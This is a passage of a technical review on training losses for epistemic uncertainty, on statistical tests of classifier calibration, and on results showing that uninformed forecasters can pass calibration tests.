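| Uncertainty remains after unlimited data | False | True | False |
| λ sets the size of the spread | No λ | True | True |
| Narrow reports are equally wide for fair and biased coins | True, all have zero width | True | True |

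### Why no loss on single labels can reward an honest spread

The results so far concern particular losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any second-order loss could do for beliefs about probabilities what proper scoring rules do for probabilities. Suppose a learner believes Q, which has mean m, and reports R. Because such a learner gives label 1 a probability of m, its expected loss is

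S(R, Q) = mL(R, 1) + (1−m)L(R, 0).

"Proper" and "strictly proper" mean the same as before, with R = Q as the honest report.

Strict propriety is impossible because the expected loss depends on the belief Q only through its mean. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) have the same mean, so learners with these two beliefs expect the same loss from any given report. A strictly proper loss would require each learner to expect less loss from reporting its own belief than from reporting the other's. But both compare the same two expected losses, so they cannot disagree about which is lower.

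The argument works for every loss with finite values, any number of classes and any report format, and it does not assume continuity. Even if learners report a credal set or a verbal rating, a loss on one label gives the same incentive to any two learners whose beliefs have the same mean.

The word "strictly" is necessary here because some losses are proper but not strictly proper. A loss that is always zero is proper because no report scores better than the honest one. A more useful example is the squared error of the mean prediction, which rewards an honest mean but does not depend on the spread. Hüllermeier's slides *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) say that no proper second-order scoring rule exists, but they define "proper" with a "less than or equal to" sign, so the zero loss is a counterexample.

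The same example is a counterexample to part of the main theorem in the 2023 paper. Case (i) of Theorem 5.1 states that a continuous loss cannot be proper if it is lower for Q than for another report exactly when Q's mean gives the observed label a higher probability. With two labels, the squared error of the mean meets these conditions, because it is continuous and falls as the mean probability of the observed label rises. But it is proper, because its expected value is lowest when the reported mean equals the believed mean.

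The published proof goes wrong where it chooses its counterexample. It compares an honest report that has a small mean m with a report that a 1 is impossible, and it needs m to be smaller than

1 / (1 + A/B),

where A is the extra loss from reporting "impossible" when the label is 1, and B is the loss it saves when the label is 0. The proof relies on continuity to find a suitable m. For squared error, A = 1 − (1−m)² = 2m − m² and B = m², so the bound equals m/2. No positive m is smaller than its own half. With more than two classes, minus the logarithm of the mean probability of the observed label also meets the ordering condition and is proper.

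Case (ii) covers losses that sometimes prefer a report whose mean gives the observed label less probability, provided the loss treats the classes roughly symmetrically. According to Bengs and colleagues, penalties that favor flat reports produce such losses. The proof of this case is sound for two labels. The paper concludes only that its results exclude a large class of losses, but the argument from the mean shows that no loss is strictly proper with single labels.

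An auditor can check whether a loss gives two reports with the same mean the same score on every label. If it does, the loss ignores their difference in spread. If it doesn't, the loss favors one of them at that mean, regardless of which is honest.

### When the target is a number

The same problem appears when a network predicts a quantity, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that the target y follows a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a second-order prediction over that mean and variance. The predicted value is γ. The two kinds of uncertainty are

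aleatoric variance = β/(α−1) and epistemic variance = β/(ν(α−1)).

The number ν acts as a count of imaginary observations of the mean, so the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν.

The main part of the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the second-order prediction, averaged over all its candidate distributions, gives to y. This average is a Student t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. It depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1+ν)/ν, so quite different outputs can give the same curve. With α = 3:

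| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total | Penalty per unit of error, 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.2 |

The labels help fix the total but cannot distinguish between the rows. That choice depends on the other part of the loss, λ|y−γ|(2ν+α), which Amini and colleagues use to penalize confidence when the prediction is wrong. For any nonzero error, a smaller ν gives a smaller penalty. A network that fully minimized this loss would drive ν to zero and attribute all the uncertainty to ignorance, even if the data were pure noise around a well-known mean.

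Amini and colleagues tested their method on nine standard data sets. It matched or beat an ensemble and another sampling method on the likelihood of the observed targets, and it made predictions about three times as fast. These results support the total uncertainty but not the split, because all three rows of the table give the targets the same likelihood. Amini and colleagues also note that λ = 0 makes the network overconfident and that a large λ inflates its uncertainty.

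Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, tried to explain why the method often works anyway. They repeated one of the original experiments 50 times, using 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ for x between −4 and 4, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. As in the original, the reported epistemic uncertainty was large outside the range of the training data. But the reported aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, far below the true value of 3. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, as expected if labels determine the total uncertainty but not how it splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

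Training lowers ν at a rate proportional to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network fits badly in the first few rounds. As the fit improves, ν falls more slowly, and training ends long before it reaches zero. The final ν therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each region. Meinert and colleagues found that ν dropped to zero almost at once when they attached a similar penalty to a simpler loss. In the evidential loss, ν is coupled to α and β, which slows its fall.

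Meinert and colleagues then trained a network that Amini and colleagues had designed to estimate depth from single photographs, using more than 27,000 indoor images. The reported epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as the width of the t-distribution, which should mostly reflect noise. They suggest that this width becomes much too large where the network fits badly, so it can indicate ignorance as long as the real noise is small.

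### The case for keeping evidential methods

Few defenders dispute the mathematics. Meinert and colleagues recommend treating evidential regression as a heuristic and validating it carefully. If a system uses its uncertainty only to decide which cases to hand to a person, the order of the cases matters more than the exact values. A method that takes little compute and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs is valuable for such a system.

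*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, takes this position. It acknowledges that minimizing its loss would not produce the right distribution. To keep the reported distribution from collapsing to a single point, it adds a term that rewards entropy and stops training early. It describes the result as a useful proxy.

This defense gives up the claim that the reported ranges are valid. It also makes the spread depend on when training stops, so two engineers with the same data and network could report different amounts of ignorance because one trained for longer. Ranking cases by spread may still be useful, but someone has to show that for each application. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods succeed at tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs even though they measure uncertainty poorly. But a scan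 can look familiar and still belong to a group with too few examples to estimate its probability well.

Another defense is that a report's origin does not matter if the report passes a good test. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes that the impossibility results have led to a general verdict against evidential learning. It argues that the field lacks principled tools for checking any second-order prediction, and it proposes a form of calibration for such predictions. The defense would be strong if ordinary test data could check the spread, but with one label per input they mostly cannot. A spread that the loss has fixed in advance can therefore go unnoticed, and the pen-and-paper calculation is one of the few ways to catch it.

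### What newer losses add

Some repairs to evidential regression change the penalty in the training loss. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the method stops learning from examples where the reported uncertainty is very high, because the gradient shrinks to zero. It adds another penalty to keep the gradient from vanishing. The added penalty can improve the fit, but it uses the same labels, so it adds no evidence about how much of the uncertainty is noise and how much is ignorance.

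*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the heuristic terms with an evidence lower bound, a standard objective in approximate Bayesian inference. The method adds a prior and a network layer that keeps the imaginary counts from growing too large. The paper proves a bound on how well the model generalizes, and in experiments the method outperformed earlier evidential methods. However, a Bayesian derivation alone does not settle how much data the prior should be weighed against. If the evidence lower bound applies to each input separately with a flat prior, it is the log loss with λ = 1. The report that minimizes this loss for a fair coin is Beta(1.5, 1.5), with a standard deviation of 0.25, after any large number of tosses.

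*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* instead changes how uncertainty is represented. It builds on possibility theory, which grades how plausible each candidate is without requiring the grades to add up to 1, as probabilities must. It therefore assumes a different account of ignorance, which may be worth having, but changing the representation does not let single labels distinguish beliefs with the same mean.

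Other methods also model where the training data lie. The posterior networks that Shen and colleagues describe estimate how densely the training examples of each class cluster around a new input, multiply this density by the number of examples in the class, and add the result to the prior's count. The spread can then respond to the amount of nearby data, provided that distance in the network's internal features reflects which scans have similar probabilities. An auditor would have to check that assumption, because the labels do not establish it.

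Shen and colleagues propose using the bootstrap, which trains many networks on random resamples of the data and uses their disagreement to measure ignorance. A single evidential network then learns to imitate those networks. For a coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the fraction of heads across resamples is 0.05. With 5 heads in 100, it is 0.022. Both values match the Bayesian formula.

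The argument about means does not apply to this approach, because the imitating network no longer learns its spread from one label. Its targets are probabilities, one from each resampled network. They form a sample from a real distribution, which a strictly proper loss can reward the network for matching. But the approach requires the computation that evidential learning was supposed to avoid. The imitating network also inherits any error that all the resampled networks share, such as a wrong assumption about smoothness.

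### Questions to ask about any loss

An auditor can put these questions to the designer of a second-order loss before seeing any test results:

1. What is the lowest-loss report for a coin with a known number of heads? If it is a point mass, any spread in the trained network comes from a restriction on the network or from incomplete training.
2. How does that report change when the number of tosses grows a hundredfold? Its standard deviation should fall about tenfold. If it stays the same, the loss probably applies its penalty to every example.
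3. Is the report narrower for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time than for a fair coin? After 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation should be a little less than half as large.
4. What happens when λ doubles? If the spread grows by about 40%, the designer has to justify the chosen λ with something other than the labels that trained the network.
5. Do two reports with the same mean ever receive different losses? If they never do, the loss ignores the spread. If they do, the auditor should find out which report it favors.
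6. Does the spread keep changing if training continues? If so, the reported ignorance depends partly on when the engineer stopped.
7. What does the method use besides one label per input? It might be a prior over models, a measure of similarity, a set of retrained networks or repeated labels. If the spread depends on that ingredient, the auditor needs separate evidence that it suits the data.

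## Testing the mean prediction for calibration

One label per scan gives little evidence about a reported spread, but it is enough to test the mean prediction. An auditor has to decide which probabilities should match the label frequencies and how to measure a mismatch, then estimate how large a mismatch could arise by chance.

### Which probabilities should match

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, report that researchers most often check confidence calibration, which compares the probability of the learner's favored label with how often that label is right. A classifier can pass this check even if it underestimates the probability of one label on every input. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance that a cast is needed for half of the scans and 30% for the rest, while the true frequencies are 80% and 40%. It favors "cast" in the first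 group and is right 80% of the time, and it favors "no cast" in the second and is right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is therefore 70%, which matches its stated confidence.

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) uses a medical example to show why the probabilities of labels other than the most likely one matter. A model that grades tumors from 1 to 4 might report (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for one patient and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for another. Confidence calibration treats these reports alike, although the second gives twice the probability of a grade 3 or 4 tumor.

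Classwise calibration checks the probability of each class separately. Full calibration checks all the class frequencies among inputs that get the same complete list of probabilities. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, but not when there are three. Suppose a classifier reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in all six possible orders, equally often:

| Reported probability of a class | True probability if the order is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | True probability for the other three orders | Average |
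|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every class passes on its own, but all six complete reports are wrong. Full calibration is therefore the right standard for someone who acts on the whole list, though testing it takes far more data.

### The binned error and its bias

With two labels, the usual measure is the binned calibration error, also known as the expected calibration error. The auditor sorts the scans into bins by predicted probability and computes

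error = Σ (n_b/n) × |share of 1s in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of scans in bin b and n is the total.

This error is above zero even for a perfect predictor. With 1,000 scans in ten bins of 100 and predictions close to 0.5, the share of 1s in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. A normally distributed quantity is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the average gap in each bin, and therefore the average error, is about 0.04. The error rises to about 0.12 with 100 bins of ten scans, and falls to about 0.013 with 10,000 labels in ten bins. A published error of 0.04 is therefore hard to interpret without the numbers of labels and bins.

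Very few bins cause the opposite problem, because gaps in different directions cancel within a bin. *Can we trust our models?* shows that the binned error approaches the true error as the numbers of bins and labels increase, if the label frequency changes at a limited rate with the prediction. The number of labels per bin must also grow. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that the bias of the squared binned error is at most K/n for K bins and n labels. For a perfect predictor with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bias is very close to K/(6n).

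An auditor can subtract this bias. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) squares the average gap in each bin, then subtracts the part that comes from multiplying each scan's residual (its label minus its prediction) by itself. The remaining terms are products of different scans' residuals, which average zero if the predictor is calibrated. For example, if a bin has 100 predictions of 0.5 and 55 labels of 1, the squared gap is 0.05² = 0.0025. The correction is also 0.0025, which is the average squared gap that chance alone would produce, so the corrected error is zero.

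### Estimates without bins

Kernel density estimators replace bins with weighted averages. To estimate the frequency of 1s at a prediction of 0.6, they give the most weight to labels of scans with predictions near 0.6. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimators because they vary smoothly with the predictions, so a computer can adjust a model step by step to reduce the error. The auditor must still choose how quickly the weights fall off, which has much the same effect as choosing a bin width.

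In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the fact that calibration error equals the largest improvement in a proper loss possible from correcting the predictions, for example by replacing every 0.7 with 0.8. They fit a correction on four fifths of the test data, measure the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once. An imperfect correction can only reduce the expected improvement, so the estimate tends to be too low. To estimate the average absolute gap, they use a loss for which the correction only has to move each prediction in the right direction.

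To compare estimators against a known calibration error, Berta and colleagues fitted a curve relating predictions to label frequencies for each of 176 real binary classifiers, then drew new labels from that curve. The median true absolute error was 0.012. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same labels overestimated the true absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true absolute error, but only 37% of the true squared error. Binning with 15 bins of equal size was statistically tied with the standard V-ECE in accuracy on the absolute error.

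V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error, so it suits an auditor who wants to show that a classifier is miscalibrated. It does not provide the upper bound on the error that a developer needs to support a claim of good calibration.

### Consistency resampling

Since even a perfect predictor has a positive binned error, the auditor needs to know how large that error would usually be. Consistency resampling answers this by simulation. Mortier and colleagues credit the calibration test to a 2019 paper by Vaicenavicius and colleagues. For 1,000 test scans, it works as follows:

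1. Compute the binned error with the real labels.
2. Draw 1,000 scans at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep their predictions.
3. Give each drawn scan an artificial label, which is 1 with the predicted probability.
4. Compute the binned error with the artificial labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and find the share of artificial errors that are at least as large as the real one.

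The artificial labels are drawn as if every prediction were exactly right. In the example with ten bins and predictions near 0.5, the artificial errors average 0.04, and about 95% of them are below 0.056. About 15% are 0.05 or more, so an error of 0.05 on the real labels would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Fewer than 1% reach 0.07. The same procedure works with any measure of calibration error and with any of the three notions of calibration.

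### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a classifier predicts p for every scan in a bin, but the true frequency is q. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the bin needs about

n = [(1.96√(p(1−p)) + 0.84√(q(1−q))) / (q−p)]²

labels. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.55, this is about 780. A gap of one point would take about 19,600. The same five points are easier to detect near the ends of the scale, where labels vary less: about 185 labels are enough if the classifier predicts 0.05 and the truth is 0.10.

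These figures are for one bin chosen in advance. If the auditor tests ten bins near 0.5 and wants to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each test needs a significance level of about 0.5%. Each bin then needs about 1,330 labels, or about 13,300 in total.

With too few labels, a test can easily miss a gap that matters. Lee and colleagues stress that failing to reject calibration does not establish it. A confidence interval is more informative. If 510 of 1,000 scans with a prediction of 0.5 have label 1, the 95% interval for the frequency runs from about 0.48 to 0.54, so the auditor can rule out a gap of more than about four percentage points in that group.

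### Kernel tests and tests at several scales

Widmann and colleagues avoid bins by comparing pairs of scans. With two labels, their squared kernel calibration error is, apart from a constant factor, the average over pairs of

(y_i − p_i)(y_j − p_j) k(p_i, p_j),

where y is the label, p is the prediction and k is a kernel, a weight that is large when the two predictions are close. One choice is k = exp(−|p_i − p_j|/0.1), which gives a weight of 0.82 to predictions of 0.50 and 0.52, and 0.02 to predictions of 0.5 and 0.9. If the predictor is calibrated, the residuals average zero and so do their products. If the truth is higher than the predictions in some region, nearby residuals tend to be positive together, and the average rises. For a broad class of kernels, the error is zero only if the predictor is fully calibrated, and the method extends to any number of classes.

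With 1,000 labels there are 499,500 pairs. A faster version uses only 500 separate pairs but is noisier. Widmann and colleagues also derive limits on the p-value that hold for any distribution of the data, but they are loose. For 1,000 predictions near 0.5, the limit for the simplest estimator falls to 5% only when the observed gap is about 11 points, whereas an ordinary test of the average would reject at about three points. Auditors can use approximations or resampling instead.

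Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, sorts the scans by prediction, multiplies each residual by the next one, and averages the products. It needs no bins or kernel. With calibrated predictions near 0.5 and 1,000 labels, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the test rejects calibration when the average exceeds 0.013.

The best test depends on the shape of the miscalibration. The table shows each test's approximate chance of detecting it at the 5% level, with 1,000 different predictions close to 0.5. In the last column, the scans are sorted by prediction, and the true probability alternates between 15 points above and 15 points below the prediction, switching after every ten scans.

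| Test | Truth is five points higher throughout | Truth alternates above and below |
|---|---|---|
| All scans in one bin | 89% | Below 5% |
| Ten bins, with consistency resampling | 55% | Below 5% |
| Neighboring scans (rankECE) | 9% | 70% |

In Chatterjee and Barber's experiments, their test had about as much power as the full kernel test and ran far faster. But the miscalibration in those experiments was extreme, with a prediction of 0.9 corresponding to a true frequency of about 0.24. Coarse bins or a wide kernel would detect far more of the small, steady errors that remain after a developer has adjusted a classifier.

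T-Cal tries several bin widths and rejects calibration if the corrected error is too large at any of them. Lee and colleagues prove that it can detect calibration errors close to the smallest that any test could reliably detect. For K classes and a mismatch that changes at a limited rate with the prediction, this smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(K+3)). A hundredfold increase in data therefore makes it about six times smaller with two classes, but only halves it with ten.

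When every prediction is different, the auditor has to make some assumption about smoothness. Otherwise, a label could depend on whether the seventh decimal of the prediction is odd or even, and no realistic sample would expose the pattern. Chatterjee and Barber show that if predictions can take any value in some interval around 0.5, then for every estimator there is a distribution where its average differs from the true squared error by at least 0.125, regardless of the sample size. The auditor can avoid this problem by asking the developer to round predictions to two decimals. The claim then covers at most 101 values, and each common value recurs often enough to check.

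### Checks within subgroups

A classifier can be calibrated overall but wrong for every patient. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of needing a cast for each of 500 adults and 500 children, and 400 of the adults and 300 of the children need one. The overall frequency is exactly 70%, but 50 more adults need casts than predicted, a difference of nearly five standard deviations.

Multicalibration rules this out if adults and children are among the chosen subgroups. The auditor has to choose the subgroups before looking at the labels, or find them in one half of the data and test them in the other. With 100 subgroups and a 5% test for each, a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail about five tests by chance. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor has to test each subgroup at the 0.05% level. Detecting a five-point gap near 0.5 then takes about 1,860 labels per subgroup instead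 of 780, which the smallest subgroups won't have.

### Data that arrive over time

A hospital may want to check a classifier every week and stop using it as soon as there is strong enough evidence of miscalibration. Repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, a calibrated classifier has about a 19% chance of failing at least one, and more checks raise that chance further.

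An anytime-valid test keeps its guarantee however often the auditor looks. One such test works like a series of bets against the classifier. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, after each label, multiplies it by

1 + λ(y − p),

where λ is a stake chosen before the label arrives. If the classifier is calibrated and the patients are independent draws from one population, this factor averages 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The auditor can reject calibration at that moment with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

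Suppose the classifier always predicts 0.5 and the true frequency is 0.55. With λ = 0.2, each label of 1 multiplies the money by 1.1 and each label of 0 multiplies it by 0.9, for an average gain of about 0.5% per label on a logarithmic scale. An auditor who doesn't know whether the prediction is too high or too low can put half of the money on each side. The test then rejects after about 740 labels on average, close to the 780 needed for a single planned test. In practice the auditor doesn't know the size of the gap either, and a poorly chosen stake slows the test down. The stake can also depend on the patient's age or other features, so the same method can check calibration within subgroups.

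### Measures that misreporting cannot improve

Developers who compete on calibration error can often lower it by making their predictions less informative. Suppose the true probabilities for 1,000 scans are spread evenly from 1/3 to 2/3. With ten equally wide bins over that range, a classifier that reports these probabilities exactly has a binned error of about 0.04. One that reports 0.5 for every scan has an error of about 0.013, because all the scans fall in one bin. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that, for every established calibration measure it examines, replacing each prediction with the average prediction never increases the measured error, whatever the labels are.

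They call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. To build one, they add up the differences between prediction and label in each bin, square each bin's total, and add the squares without dividing by the size of the bin. If r is the report and p the true probability, the expected squared total for a bin is

(Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The second term has the same total however the scans are divided among the bins, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving scans between them. The first term is zero for a truthful report. The measure Hartline and colleagues recommend splits the scale into two bins at a random point and averages over all possible points. It also gives a fast calibration test.

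A truthful score does not reward hiding information, but it rewards providing information only slightly. In the example, the expected score is 0.000241 for the exact probabilities and 0.000250 for a constant 0.5. Chance variation between data sets is much larger than that difference.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the approach to more than two classes. Because a forecaster can also change which label it favors, they add a term to the confidence calibration error, equal to the share of wrong favored labels divided by the number of examples. They compared image classifiers at different stages of training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With the usual confidence error, changing from five bins to 2,000 could reverse the ranking, so better classifiers appeared less calibrated. The truthful errors gave much the same ranking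 with either number of bins.

This stability is useful, but it is only partly about calibration. For a calibrated classifier, the truthful error is proportional to the expected value of an ordinary proper loss, so it mostly ranks nearly calibrated classifiers by predictive quality. An auditor who wants to know only whether the probabilities match the frequencies still needs a calibration test.

Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next prediction have more ways to manipulate the error. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, describe a forecaster who faces a run of fair coin tosses, then a run of certain 0s and a run of certain 1s. As a weather example, suppose there are 100 days with a 50% chance of rain, then 100 days that are certain to be dry and 100 that are certain to be wet. It rains on 56 of the first 100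 days. An honest forecaster, who predicted 50% on each of those days, has a calibration error of 6/300 = 0.02. A strategic forecaster makes the same predictions but also forecasts 50% on 12 of the dry days. It has then rained on exactly half of the 112 days with a 50% forecast, so the error is zero.

Gokul and colleagues prove that, in the sequential setting, no measure that separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can completely remove the incentive to misreport. But they construct measures for which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks toward zero as the number of forecasts grows. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that an earlier, approximately truthful measure does not limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts.

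### What a calibrated mean can miss

Widmann and colleagues point out that a model that always reports the overall share of each tumor grade is calibrated but highly inaccurate. Forecasters with no knowledge of what they predict can pass some calibration tests too. Splitting the squared error into three parts shows what such forecasts lack. If θ is a scan's true probability and c is the average θ among scans with the same prediction p, then

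average (p − y)² = average (p − c)² + average (θ − c)² + average θ(1 − θ).

The first part is the squared calibration error. The middle part is the grouping loss, which comes from treating different scans alike, and the last is the randomness of the labels. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples, assuming that every adult has a true probability of 0.8 and every child 0.6.

| Scans and prediction | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Label randomness |
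|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous, prediction 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Adults and children, prediction 0.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Clear breaks and clear non-breaks, prediction 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three classifiers pass any calibration test that uses only predictions and labels. Suppose scans with the same prediction are split into groups by a feature such as the faint line. The variance of the label frequencies across these groups, corrected for sampling noise, gives a lower bound on the grouping loss.

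The correction matters as much here as it does for the binned error. If an auditor divides 1,000 scans into 100 groups of ten and every scan has a true probability of 0.5, the group frequencies have a variance of about 0.025 from chance alone. That variance is more than twice the real grouping loss in the example with adults and children.

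## Forecasters who pass calibration tests without knowledge

A classifier that gives every patient the same probability of a cast, equal to the overall share of casts, is calibrated, but its developer has to know that share. A forecaster that sees each outcome before making the next forecast can be calibrated without knowing it. Economists and statisticians have studied such forecasters since the 1980s, usually with rain as the example.

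### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a coherent forecaster, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability. Each evening it gives a probability of rain for the next day, based on everything that has happened so far. Its forecasts are then checked on a subset of days, chosen by any rule that selects each day without using that day's outcome or later ones. Dawid proved that if infinitely many days are selected, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days will approach its average forecast for them.

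This certainty is hard to defend. Suppose the forecaster also states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of 100 days. The chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion under the forecaster's own probabilities. Most people would start raising their medians. A coherent forecaster cannot make this correction, because each median already takes all the earlier days into account. Dawid concluded that forecasters should hold their own beliefs as tentatively as the output of a statistical program and revise them after a clear failure, even though doing so is incoherent.

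Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some set of beliefs would be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled it out in one page. Whatever forecasts a forecaster's beliefs produce, the chance of rain can be set to p + 0.5 after a forecast p of at most 0.5, and to 1 − p after a higher one. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on about 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. A simpler rule makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

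### How a random choice defeats the opponent

Both of these opponents have to know the forecast before they choose the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster choose its forecast at random. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the opponent as seeing everything the forecaster does except the random draw. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can get as close to calibration as it likes, whatever weather the opponent chooses. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

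Pomatto's lecture notes *Calibration and Approachability* give a version simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster says only 25% or 75%. It passes if, in the long run, it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. Let A be rainy days minus dry days among the 25% days, and let B be dry days minus rainy days among the 75% days. Positive values count against the forecaster. If A is zero or negative, the forecaster says 25%. If B is zero or negative, it says 75%. If both are positive, it says 25% with probability B/(A+B) and 75% otherwise.

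Suppose A = 2 and B = 4, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 2/3. The table shows how A² + B² changes from its current value of 20.

| Weather | Forecast 25% (probability 2/3) | Forecast 75% (probability 1/3) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | A rises to 3: +5 | B falls to 3: −7 | +1 |
| No rain | A falls to 1: −3 | B rises to 5: +9 | +1 |

For every positive A and B, the opponent gains the same amount from either kind of weather. If the sum counts only positive values, it also grows by at most 1 on the other days. After T days it is therefore at most T on average, so A and B are typically no larger than √T. For 10,000 days, √T is 100 days, or 1% of the total. The forecaster achieves this with two counters and some coin tosses, without knowing anything about the weather.

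Hart shows that a forecaster choosing among N evenly spaced values can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for one point. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities may be no faster. If those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the forecaster rounds them to N values, each value comes up about T/N times over T days, and reaching an error of 1/N still takes on the order of N³ days.

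In Hart's bound, the total error over T days grows like T^(2/3), so the average error per day shrinks toward zero like T^(−1/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowers the exponent to about 0.663, the first explicit value below 2/3. The best known lower bound, cited in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026), has an exponent of about 0.544.

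### Sandroni's theorem

A natural response is to look for a better test than calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that no other test helps if it meets two conditions. Foster and Vohra (2011), in the survey *Calibration*, state them as follows:

- The test is finite. After n days it returns a pass or a fail, based on the n forecasts and the n outcomes.
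- A true expert passes. Whatever process generates the weather, a forecaster that reports the actual probability of rain each day, given the past, passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

Under these conditions, some randomised forecasting method passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of n outcomes. For example, if an expert is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of passing, a forecaster who knows only the test can get the same guarantee.

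The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wants to pass, and an opponent who picks the weather.

1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal its strategy first. The strategy may involve random choices among weather processes, but such a mixture is itself a weather process, with a definite probability of rain after each history.
2. The forecaster can calculate these probabilities and report them. This makes it a true expert on that opponent, so it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
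3. The minimax theorem of game theory now applies. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, it also has a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them.
4. The opponent's strategies include every fixed sequence of rainy and dry days, so the forecaster's single strategy works on each of those sequences.

The third step is valid for finite games in which the players may randomise. This kind of inference isn't valid in general because, as Hart remarks, every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. Sandroni used an extension of the finite result that covers infinitely many strategies.

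Suppose a test requires a forecaster to give the actual ten-day sequence of rainy and dry days a probability above 1/1,024, which is what it would have if each day were a fair coin toss. In an example from Pomatto's notes, an ignorant forecaster can pass such a test almost every time by picking one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, giving it probability zero, and giving each of the others 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs. A stricter test could require 20 times the coin's probability. No ignorant forecaster can guarantee itself more than a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test, but a true expert would also fail it whenever each day's weather really is as random as a fair coin toss.

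Adding more checks doesn't help much. Foster and Vohra report in their survey that an ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated on any countable collection of subsequences, such as the even days or the days after rain. Drawing the test at random from a known list doesn't help either, because the draw and the tests together form another test that experts pass. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note in *A nonmanipulable test* that no single strategy passes all such tests at once, so keeping the list secret is more promising.

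### Escapes and their costs

A test with no deadline for passing a forecaster can avoid the theorem's conclusion. In Pomatto's example, the tester finds, for each theory a forecaster might announce, a number n such that the theory gives less than 5% probability to "the first n swans are white and a later one is black". The tester rejects the theory if that happens, so a true expert fails less than 5% of the time. A forecaster that picks at random from a finite list of theories is certain to fail if enough white swans come before a black one.

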